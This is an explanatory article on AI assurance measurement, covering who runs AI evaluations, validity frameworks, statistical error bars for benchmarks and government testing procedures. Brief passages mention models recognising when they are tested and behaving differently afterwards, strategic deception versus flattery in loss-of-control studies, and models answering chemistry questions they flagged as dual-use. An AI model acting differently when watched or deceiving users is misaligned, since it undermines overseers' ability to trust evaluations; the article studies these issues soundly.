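# Who produces the measurement science behind AI assurance

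## What AI assurance asks of measurement, and who does the measuring

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. It is for people who did not build the system and usually cannot inspect it, such as a hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic tool or a government worried that a chatbot will help somebody make a weapon. Most of the evidence they need comes from tests, which somebody has to invent, run and interpret.

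Definitions of AI assurance differ on who may provide it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) includes work by a system's developer, by the firm that deploys it and by outside providers. The definition in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from the newsletter fathomai, requires independence, so a vendor's checks on its own product do not count. The British definition fits present practice better, because the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) produce much of the evidence about their own models. But it requires readers to distinguish first-party evidence, which comes from a model's developer, from third-party evidence, which comes from anyone else.

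Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure something validly and state how uncertain the result is. Industrial countries have long had public institutes for it, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Since 2023 several governments have added institutes specifically for testing AI, beginning with what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one, part of NIST, opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* describes a presidential order of 29 September 2026 that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". After that order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence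 (CAISSI). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced.

### From a claim to a score and back

An assurance claim is a statement about a system, and somebody else will act on that statement. Several steps connect the claim to the action. The claim refers to a concept, which a test turns into something observable. The test produces a score with some uncertainty, and somebody uses that score to infer what will happen in real use.

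Suppose a lab announces, shortly before releasing a model, that the model gives a novice no meaningful help with a dangerous task such as making a toxic chemical. Nobody can test that claim as it stands. "Novice" could mean a teenager or a biology graduate who has never worked in a chemistry laboratory, and "help" could mean one correct answer or weeks of coaching. The claim also lacks a baseline for comparison, such as the help a novice could get from a library.

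Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take a framework from the social sciences that deals with this stage. It separates the background concept, meaning everything people may have in mind when they use a word, from the systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. In the novice case the usual word is "uplift", and one explicit definition would be:

uplift = chance of success with the model and the internet − chance of success with the internet alone

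The definition still needs a population, a task, a time limit and a rule for what counts as success. It also needs a threshold for "meaningful", which depends on how much risk a society will accept. Chemists and programmers have no special right to decide that. Wallach and colleagues want testers to settle the definition separately from the test so that people without technical training can join the argument about it.

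The next step is the test, which can be a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US centre to study how much a language model could help a novice with chemistry. It has 600 expert-curated questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%.

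Those percentages measure how accurately the models answered, not whether anyone got better at chemistry. Inferring uplift from accuracy requires assuming that novices would think to ask such questions, would notice the wrong answers and could carry out the right ones. A controlled trial avoids some of these assumptions by giving the model to one group and withholding it from another, then having both groups do a harmless task in place of the dangerous one.

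A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure. Trials can lack it too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names two threats that apply to the novice case. The first is construct-irrelevant variance. If graders mark written plans, a model may raise the marks through fluent prose alone. The second is construct underrepresentation. If the trial ends with a written plan, it leaves out the hands-on work, where a beginner may well fail, and this omission could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

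Reliability is a separate property. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when run again. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models as graders of other models' work, takes this test-retest sense from social science measurement theory. Reliability matters for AI because a model can give different answers to the same question. But reliability alone is worth little, because a test that gives the same wrong answer every time is still reliable.

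The score can also be imprecise. Suppose 50 volunteers work with the model and 50 without it, and five of the first group succeed against three of the second. The measured uplift is 4 percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about −7 to +15 points. The lab could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift, but it could not conclude that the model gives no meaningful help, since the same data fit a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 6% to 20%.

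The last link is the inference to real use, which depends on external validity, or whether results obtained under test conditions hold outside them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) formalizes this inference as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. The paper is about benchmarks for prediction models, but the formula also fits the trial. There, A would include at least the assumptions that the volunteers resemble the people who might try the real thing, that the stand-in task is hard in the same places, that the released model is the one in the trial, and that a determined person with six months would not do much better than a volunteer with two weeks.

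Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step procedure from psychological and educational testing, in which one defines the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it holds, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. After the fourth step, the lab might replace its original announcement with one that is less reassuring but that a regulator can use: "Over two weeks, access to this version of the model probably raised untrained volunteers' chance of finishing a harmless task of similar difficulty by no more than 15 points."

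### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The novice claim is about ability. Testing ability requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and tuning to bring out the model's best performance. A success shows that the model has the ability, provided it did not cheat or remember the answer, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up early or that the model refused to try. Refusals are a particular problem when testing for misuse, because users may find ways around them. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give the US centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can test the models' underlying abilities.

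Other claims are about a model's tendencies, for example that it will not deceive its user or will refuse a dangerous request. Testing these claims means measuring how often the behaviour occurs across the situations the model will meet, not the model's best performance, so the result depends heavily on which situations are chosen. Models can also tell, to some extent, when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), so a model that behaves well during a test may behave differently afterwards.

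DualChem provides evidence of both ability, measured by accuracy, and behavior. To study behavior, Scale checked whether models answered the questions that they themselves had flagged as having possible harmful uses, and in most cases they did. Its researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. No single score can express both ability and behavior, and a model that is mediocre at chemistry but answers risky questions freely poses a different problem from one that is excellent at chemistry but strict about what it answers.

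Tests of tendency have their own validity problem, because different dispositions can produce the same behaviour. A model that tells a user something false may be pursuing a hidden aim or merely flattering the user. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric for judging studies in this area. To earn the top grade for construct validity, a study must define its concept precisely, distinguish it from related concepts (for example, strategic deception from flattery), and test or at least address more ordinary explanations, such as memorised text or obedience to instructions.

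### How unsettled the science is

Much of this remains open. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman list 21 open questions under ten headings and describe them as only a selection. The post appeared on the research blog of CAISI, the US centre, and the trade magazine Quality Digest reprinted it in January 2026.

Some of the questions are about the tests themselves: how the designer of an evaluation can develop construct validity, how far results from before a release predict what happens after it, how a tester can find out how much of a benchmark was already in a model's training data, and when one AI system may grade another. Others are about interpreting the results: how to state uncertainty, which human baseline to compare with, how to combine findings from different evaluations, and what to report. The rest are about measurement in the field.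 One of these, which is very close to the novice claim, is how to find out reproducibly whether AI helps people carry out physical tasks such as realistic biological laboratory research.

Only some of these are open research problems. Statisticians have long known how to put error bars on a success rate, so when a benchmark report omits them, as Keller and colleagues complain that some do, the cause is habit. That habit can change: NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a Chinese model, plots the model's scores for writing working software attacks with 95% confidence intervals. The open research problems include whether a model's internal activations allow more reliable measurements than its outputs, and how to predict real-world harm from tests run before release.

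Official guidance is new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Advice on the novice case came later. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft on 24 November. Researchers also do not share a vocabulary. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 730 recommendations from 52 studies of evaluation practice and found "evaluation" used for anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of risk to whole systems.

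Researchers also disagree about where the missing theory should come from. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluation makes little use of metrology and has no general theory of measurement, and proposes to build one on formal foundations. Wallach and colleagues would rather borrow from the social sciences, pointing out that social scientists have measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years. For claims like the novice one, borrowing looks like the better start. There is no standard novice to test against, as there are reference temperatures for checking a thermometer. The hard parts of the chain are the definition and the final inference, where the social sciences have the experience. Metrology has more to offer on the steps in between, where it can help with stating and comparing uncertainties.

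### Who produces the evidence

Government testing of this kind is much older than current models. According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, the institute began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, mostly for accuracy and robustness. Fingerprint identification is well suited to testing because two prints either come from the same finger or do not, and a tester with a well-documented collection knows which.

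In the late 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA turned similar ideas into a general method. As Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it, everyone gets the same problem and the same public data for building a system, and the systems are scored on data their builders have not seen. A famous benchmark of this type is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose name includes NIST's. Current methods read about 99.87% of the digits correctly, so the test no longer separates good systems from better ones. NIST still works in this tradition. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation grades models in selected areas on its own data. The method works where somebody already has the right answers, and nobody has them for the novice claim.

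NIST is now one of many organizations working on measurement for AI assurance. The table groups them by purpose, by what they can access and by what they mostly publish.

| Producer | Mandate | Access to models | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrology institutes (NIST; the National Physical Laboratory, which has a new centre for AI measurement) | Develop measurement methods and support standards | Public models and systems that developers submit | Test methods, guidelines, evaluations on withheld data |
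| Other government laboratories (such as those of the US energy and defence departments) | Serve their own agency's mission, often national security | By agreement with developers or through CAISSI, at times in classified settings | Specialist tests of security risks, little of it public |
| AI safety and security institutes (UK AISI, CAISSI) | Test advanced models for serious risks and improve the methods | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards |
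| Universities | Research and teaching | Mostly public interfaces and downloadable models | Theory of validity, new benchmarks, criticism of old ones |
| Nonprofit evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI) | Study capabilities and risks in the public interest | Public models, plus early access where a lab grants it | Long tasks for AI agents (METR), tests for deception (Apollo), benchmarks and trend data (Epoch) |
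| Commercial evaluators (Scale AI, Vals AI) | Sell testing, data or rankings | Public interfaces, more under contract | Benchmarks, many on professional work |
| Frontier labs | Build and sell models, and test them under their own safety policies | Complete, including unfinished versions | System cards, the reports they publish with new models |

The rows overlap. A company and a government centre produced DualChem together. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)* is a joint research centre with NIST. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) received support from AIMSEC and also from the AI lab of the bank BNY. Most of the researchers behind the social-science framework work at Microsoft, which sells AI systems. So some of the sharpest criticism of how the industry measures its products comes from its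 own employees, and a researcher's employer is a poor guide to the quality of a method.

The labs can test anything they have built, at any stage. Everyone else can test only what is on the market or what a lab agrees to show them. The US centre's mandate rests on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, Edwards reports. Commercial providers often have less access. In the UK government's roadmap, they name lack of information about the systems as a barrier to their work, and the firms under audit may withhold that information to protect trade secrets. Many evaluators also do business with the companies whose systems they might have to judge. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane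 Intelligence, told fathomai that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" while the field remains so incomplete.

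## Statistics and validity: what a test score supports

A benchmark score can mislead because it is imprecise, which is a statistical problem, or because it does not mean what its publisher thinks it means, which is a validity problem.

NIST took up the statistical problem in February 2026 in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three popular benchmarks, ran simulations, and compared several ways of working out how far a score can be trusted. Three of the six authors also wrote the list of open questions on the US centre's research blog.

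### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Evaluators tend to report the share of correct answers without saying which of two quantities they mean. Keller and colleagues define benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as its performance on all the questions of that kind that somebody might have asked. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Benchmark accuracy shows which model does better on those questions, but a laboratory that wants to know how a model will handle its own chemistry questions needs at least generalized accuracy. The average score estimates both, but with very different uncertainty.

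The difference takes only a few lines to derive. Models answer the same question differently on different runs, so each question *i* has some probability *p_i* that the model gets it right. Suppose a tester asks *n* questions *K* times each and averages everything. A single answer, marked 1 or 0, has variance *p_i*(1 − *p_i*). Averaging *K* independent answers divides that by *K*, and averaging over *n* questions divides it by *n* as well. If the questions are fixed, nothing else varies:

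variance for benchmark accuracy = E[p(1 − p)] / (nK)

Here E means the average over questions. For generalized accuracy the questions are only a sample, and another sample might have been easier or harder. The probabilities differ from question to question with variance Var(p), so the average of *n* of them has variance Var(p)/n. By the law of total variance the two parts add up:

variance for generalized accuracy = E[p(1 − p)] / (nK) + Var(p) / n

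The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The number of runs, *K*, appears only in the first term. Running the benchmark a thousand times would therefore measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but most of the uncertainty about generalized accuracy could remain, because only adding questions reduces Var(p)/n.

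Suppose a model averages 80% on 198 questions with ten runs each, with Var(p) = 0.12 and E[p(1 − p)] = 0.04. (These two must add up to 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 when answers are marked right or wrong.) For the model's accuracy on this benchmark, the variance is 0.04/1,980, or about 0.00002, which gives a standard error of 0.45 points and an interval of ±0.9 points, or about 79% to 81%. For its accuracy on questions of this kind, the variance also includes 0.12/198, or about 0.0006, which raises the standard error to 2.5 points and widens the interval to ±4.9 points, or about 75% to 85%.

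Keller and colleagues compare three ways of estimating these quantities. The simple average divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n. The regression-free method uses repeated runs and a separate formula for each target, as above. The third uses a generalized linear mixed model. The table shows the first two applied to the worked example, along with the common mistake of treating all 1,980 answers as independent.

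| Method | Interval it gives | Correct interval for benchmark accuracy | Correct interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average, one run per question | ±5.6 | ±2.8 | ±5.6 |
| All 1,980 answers pooled | ±1.8 | ±0.9 | ±4.9 |
| Regression-free, ten runs per question | ±0.9 or ±4.9, depending on the target | ±0.9 | ±4.9 |

The pooled interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy and much too narrow for generalized accuracy. The interval from the simple average is right for generalized accuracy but twice as wide as necessary for benchmark accuracy. A tester with only one run per question cannot do much better, because variation within questions cannot then be separated from variation between them.

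The GPQA-Diamond charts in NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes AI 800-3, have the same pattern. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gives much wider intervals than the regression-free method. For generalized accuracy, the simple average again gives the widest intervals and the mixed model gives the narrowest, but the estimates barely differ between methods.

### When is a lead of three points real?

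Suppose a second model scores 77% on the same 198 questions, with about the same two variances as the first. The variance of the difference between independent scores is the sum of their variances. The first model's lead in benchmark accuracy is therefore 3 ± 1.2 points, so it is better at these questions. Its lead in generalized accuracy is 3 ± 6.9 points, so the second model could well be the better one. NIST warns that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

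The figure of ±6.9 is too pessimistic, though, because both models answered the same questions. If the sample happened to be easy, it was probably easy for both, and that part of the luck cancels when the tester subtracts the scores question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this pairing when comparing models. Evan Miller works at Anthropic, so the advice came from inside a lab more than a year before the NIST report. With pairing, the part of the variance due to the choice of questions becomes

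[Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B)] / n

and the gain depends on how far the two models find the same questions hard. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' probabilities shrinks the interval from ±6.9 to ±5.0, and a correlation of 0.9 shrinks it to ±2.5. The three-point lead becomes statistically significant once the correlation passes about 0.84.

A reader who has only two published averages cannot do this calculation. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations as well. This would take little extra work, since developers already have the question-level results, and it would let outsiders check claims that one model beats another.

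The same mathematics gives the number of questions a benchmark needs. A benchmark would need about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference between the two models in the example, at the usual 5% significance level and if their correlation is 0.5. Miller works through a similar case, arrives at 969, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, which is about five times as many as GPQA-Diamond has.

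Repeated runs can make up for some of the shortfall, but how much depends on the model. Miller shows that they can remove up to two thirds of the variance if question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. In the worked example they can remove at most a quarter, because the model mostly gets each question right every time or wrong every time. On multiple-choice tests, testers can skip the repeats and use the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, but only if the model doesn't reason before it answers.

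Miller advises against another shortcut, which is to turn down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Doing so changes the model being tested and may simply move the randomness from the answers into the questions. In a true/false test with evenly spread difficulty, setting the temperature to zero rounds every probability of a correct answer to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

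The paper's largest correction is for related questions. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and the MGSM benchmark contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that misreads a passage may fail every question about it, so the questions are not independent. Clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed, account for this. They raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points with Anthropic's own models, and tripled it on the reading test DROP. Miller therefore judged that the confidence intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

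In an invented example from the paper, one model leads by 2.5 points on a test of 5,000 mathematics problems, and its rival leads by about 3 points on both a coding test and MGSM. Only the first model's lead remains significant after pairing and, where it applies, clustering, even though the rival scores higher on two of the three tests.

All of these methods existed before 2024. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which announced the paper, called the question "surprisingly understudied". That seems fair for a field that had been ranking models by their averages. NIST mainly added the distinction between the two targets. Miller assumes throughout that the questions come from a larger population. This is the right assumption for generalized accuracy, but it gives needlessly wide intervals for accuracy on the benchmark itself.

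### Mixed models and item response theory

The third method in AI 800-3 replaces averages with an explicit model of how answers come about. In its simplest form,

log[p / (1 − p)] = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

An AI model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The method estimates a fixed ability for each model and treats the question difficulties as random draws from one distribution, usually a bell curve. It is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random quantities.

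Educational testers call this simplest form the Rasch model. It belongs to item response theory, which they use to compare students who sat different exam papers. More complex versions also give each question a discrimination value, which measures how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. University researchers tried such tools on AI well before NIST did. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) examined what could be learned about a system beyond its average score, such as how consistent it is. Its artificial examples include systems that always score zero and are therefore perfectly consistent. *AI Cartography* (2026) estimated ability and discrimination across many benchmarks, and also divided the variation in scores among the model's architecture, the benchmark, the contributor and the deployment. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applied the Rasch model to AI systems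 that grade other systems' work.

The first benefit for evaluators is precision. In NIST's tests, mixed models gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as the regression-free method, but with narrower intervals. This precision depends on extra assumptions about how difficulty is distributed. NIST claims the advantage only for well-specified models, and notes that the method offers ways to check whether its assumptions fit.

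The second benefit is information about the benchmark. GPQA-Diamond's question writers had labelled each question as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level. NIST estimated how difficult each question was for the 22 models and found only a weak relationship with those labels. The three groups had almost the same median difficulty, though the undergraduate group had more very easy and very hard questions. Chemistry questions were clearly harder for the models than physics or biology questions.

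NIST suggests that models and people may find different things difficult, or that the writers may have misjudged how hard their questions are even for people. No humans took part in the analysis, so the data cannot show which explanation is right. Both are a problem for describing a model as having reached "expert level", because that phrase relies on a human scale of difficulty, which on this benchmark does little to predict which questions a model will fail.

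Mixed models also split the variation in results into the two parts from the derivation above. A group of models scored about 83% on average on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Penguins in a Table consists of word problems about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies requires models to judge whether an argument is logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table problems, while models were more likely to answer the same question differently on different runs of Formal Fallacies. Asking a model twice is therefore more useful for judging arguments like these than for table problems, where a second try will mostly repeat the first result. NIST applied the same analysis to the languages of Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of general knowledge.

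Such methods are spreading beyond NIST. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares model behaviour on safety benchmarks under several conditions, including with and without web search, and uses mixed models to account for repeated answers to the same prompt.

### Small and expensive tests

A single attempt at testing an AI agent, which carries out long tasks with tools, can cost hundreds of dollars in computing, while thousands of multiple-choice questions are cheap. Agent testers therefore have few tasks and few attempts, and the usual error bars become unreliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make this objection to methods that, like Miller's formulas, rely on the central limit theorem, the result that makes averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve.

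An extreme case shows the problem. Suppose a model refuses all of 30 dangerous requests. The standard formula, √[s(1 − s)/n] for an average score s, gives a standard error of zero, as if the refusal rate were known to be exactly 100%. But a model that refuses only 91% of such requests would still get a perfect score about 6 times in 100. Safety tests often produce results close to 0% or 100%, so this matters more for assurance than it does for rankings. (The 80% example above, with 198 questions, is far enough from both ends for the approximation to hold up.)

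Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at UK AISI (2025) proposed a remedy in *HiBayES*. It combines mixed models with Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst states beforehand how plausible different values are (the prior) and updates this with the data. The method groups attempts within tasks, tasks within subject areas and subject areas within domains, and estimates all levels together. Each estimate draws on related results, so the estimate for an area with few tasks moves towards the average of the other areas. Statisticians call this partial pooling. UK AISI released the method as free software for analysing logs from Inspect, its own testing tool, as its *HiBayES* page describes.

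The most useful finding comes from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. The team ran four models on it, some at several levels of reasoning effort, for 11,650 attempts in total. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A standard model of success rates fits such data badly, and a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted better. In the derivation's terms, Var(p) is large here and E[p(1 − p)] is small, so money for a tenth attempt at the same task would usually be better spent on a new task.

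Luettgau and colleagues' case against ordinary statistics is weaker than they suggest. They acknowledge Miller's error bars as a start, but report that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their own intervals and so lead to overconfidence. However, their plots compare 95% intervals with single standard errors, which are about half as wide by definition. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions, their interval runs from 44% to 49%, and an ordinary 95% interval around the same average runs from 44% to 50%. On 6,768 reasoning questions, both methods give 83% to 85%. With that much data the two methods agree, as they also did when the team compared Claude with GPT-4o on a coding and a reading benchmark.

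Their objection to the overall average is stronger. Pooling all 8,025 answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall score near the midpoint between the reasoning and coding scores, at roughly 66%. Which figure is right depends on whether coding should count as much as reasoning, and that can't be settled by a formula. An analyst could also give the two domains equal weight without using Bayesian methods.

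The prior matters most when data are scarce, and the example is less reassuring in that case. The prior in the Claude analysis put the typical difference between domains at only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or 2 to 3 percentage points for scores near 50%. The two domains actually differed by about 1.8. Thousands of answers easily overrode the prior, but ten per domain would not have, and the method would have pulled the two scores most of the way together. Luettgau and colleagues reply to such worries that a prior is at least a written assumption that others can criticise. They recommend checking what it implies before the analysis, and their reply is adequate only if somebody does so.

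One of their rules treats two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule should not be followed as it stands, because a model tested on only a handful of tasks has a very wide interval, which will contain almost any other model's interval. Testers could then call two models equivalent when they have too little data to tell. Testers who want to show equivalence should decide in advance how large a difference they would consider negligible, then check whether the interval for the difference between the models stays within that range.

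Later work gives the hierarchical approach some support. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that those that ignore the hierarchy give biased estimates, which can lead to false claims that models differ. Its Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a resampling method that also accounts for clusters. A strong prior would also produce this stability, so it does not prove that the estimates are right. Hierarchical models may also save money. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses them to check whether stopping an evaluation early leads to the same conclusions as running all 2,000 trials.

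Reporting some measure of uncertainty, which is commonly left out, matters more than choosing between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small AI evaluations, adopts a non-Bayesian approach but acknowledges that one of its own recommendations favours Bayesian methods. It treats omitting uncertainty as a far greater risk than choosing the wrong approach. The case of the 30 refusals supports this view, because an exact non-Bayesian calculation and a Bayesian one with a flat prior both give a lower limit of around 90%.

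### Assumptions outside the error bars

Every interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger population. Benchmark questions are not sampled at random, because experts write them and editors discard some. The population exists only in the analyst's description. A population described as "graduate-level science questions" could include essays and laboratory problems, which GPQA-Diamond leaves out. The interval of ±4.9 points reflects how much the score might vary if the same process, with the same kind of writers and the same multiple-choice format, had produced a different 198 questions. It does not account for a change of format or field.

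The questions must also be new to the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka list this among the conditions for inferring a model's expected error from its measured error, alongside conditions on sampling and dataset size. If a developer's training data included some of the questions, the model becomes more likely to answer those questions correctly, but not the others in the population. Its high benchmark accuracy is then real, but it overstates generalized accuracy by an amount that no standard error measures. Contamination can even narrow the confidence interval, because a model that has memorised the answers answers very consistently.

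Repeated runs capture only some of the variation that users will meet. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists several sources of variation, including sampling from the model, differences in hardware, randomness in the test environment and the evaluation procedure. Ten runs on one afternoon, with one prompt and one set of tools, mostly measure variation from sampling. Grading errors are a separate problem. When one AI system grades another's answers, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns against computing statistics on the raw grades, because a grader that is consistently too generous shifts every score without widening the error bars.

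The mixed models assume that one scale of difficulty fits all the AI models. If a question about organic chemistry is easy for one company's models and hard for another's, a single difficulty estimate fits neither group well. Analysts can add terms for such differences, but the 22 models come from far fewer companies, which leaves few independent cases for estimating those terms.

### From a score to a claim about ability

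Suppose all these assumptions hold and a model's generalized accuracy is 80%, give or take 5 points. The statistics described so far still can't be used to judge a developer's claim that the model reasons like a scientist with a doctorate, because the formulas contain no term for reasoning.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for this step. The team comes from Stanford, MIT and Cornell Tech, and Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* restates the method for policymakers. The method starts by identifying whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, while a construct is an abstract quality such as mathematical reasoning. The further the claim is from what the tester measured, the more evidence it needs. The table applies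 the method's five types of evidence to GPQA, the larger benchmark that includes GPQA-Diamond.

| Type of validity | Question | Evidence for GPQA, according to Salaudeen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Experts wrote the questions, but some subfields may be missing or overrepresented |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with an accepted standard, or predict a later outcome? | Human experts provide a comparison; nobody has tested whether scores predict later performance |
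| Construct | Does the test measure the concept, and only that? | Unclear, since knowledge and memory may explain a good score as well as reasoning does |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | The format resembles university exams, without comparison to other science tests |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Readers may mistake success on exam questions for broad ability, and replace workers with unsuitable systems |

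How much each type of validity matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model accurately answers multiple-choice questions in these three sciences, the main concerns are content and external validity, which the intervals for generalized accuracy partly address. If the claim is that it answers scientific questions in general, someone has to show that GPQA scores predict performance on other scientific questions. If the claim is that it reasons, all five types matter, and construct validity matters most. A tester would have to show that the score correlates with scores on other reasoning tests, and not just with scores on memory tests.

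Wallach and colleagues start instead with the concept to be measured. Their framework moves from a vague concept to an explicit one, then to measurement instruments, and finally to the measurements. One of their examples is text that demeans social groups. The researchers first choose the groups, then look in linguistics and social psychology for observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They define the measurement as the number of these patterns in a model's output, and only then decide who will count them and with what instructions. In the next step, which they call interrogation, anyone may challenge the definition or the counting. A colleague might notice, for example, that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs.

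The two approaches disagree about what to do with a flawed test. Salaudeen and colleagues object that much earlier work sets conditions for perfect measurement, which leads people to discard evidence that could have supported a narrower claim. They also don't require a definition of the concept when prediction is enough. If scores on mathematics olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook algebra, a school may use the olympiad scores as evidence of performance on textbook algebra, even if nobody can agree on what mathematical reasoning is.

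This advice is practical for anyone who has to work with published scores, which is most people outside the labs. But a correlation found in past models can break once developers train their models on olympiad problems, because olympiad scores then rise, but algebra skill may not. This problem is easier to avoid with a test grounded in a definition, since testers can write new questions from the definition when the old ones stop being useful. Working from definitions is slower, but it is safer for a regulator commissioning a test that companies will have an incentive to pass.

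Neither group finished the statistical part. Wallach and colleagues note that the population and how it is sampled largely determine what a measurement means, but they place both outside their four levels. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, also from Microsoft Research, includes both and calls for evaluators to define the contexts of use and the metrics as carefully as the concept being measured. NIST's generalized accuracy fits this approach because it is an inference to a population, so it is meaningful only once someone has specified that population.

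Psychologists judge a test of working memory partly by how it relates to other abilities and other tests. They call this web of relations a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues want such a network for AI but concede that none exists yet. Borrowing the human one would be risky, because human labels of difficulty poorly matched the difficulty for models.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines whether a single underlying capability explains how frontier models score on economic benchmarks. One kind of test looks at the structure of the correlations among benchmarks. Another leaves out one benchmark at a time and checks whether a single index predicts the missing scores as well as several separate factors do. The two kinds of test disagree, so it is still unclear how many abilities these scores reflect.

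## Government standards, protocols and joint tests

Two competent evaluators can test the same model and publish different scores because one worded the questions differently, let the model reason for longer or marked its answers more strictly. Government bodies try to limit such differences by writing shared procedures and running joint tests to see where those procedures fail. Metrology institutes would also like AI evaluation to have a reference to which laboratories can trace their results, as physical measurement has had for over a century.

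### A procedure for outside evaluators

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, the first procedure its ten members have agreed on. It builds on UK AISI's February list of shared principles, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators who run automated tests of language models, and assumed they would use tests built by others.

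Suppose a chemical company hires an evaluator to find out which of two models would better answer its researchers' questions. The evaluator first writes down the objective, because the later choices depend on it. A buyer wants to know how the models perform in ordinary use, while a government worried about cyberattacks wants to know the most a model can do. The document's glossary also says it is best practice to preregister, which means writing and approving the plan before starting to work with the model.

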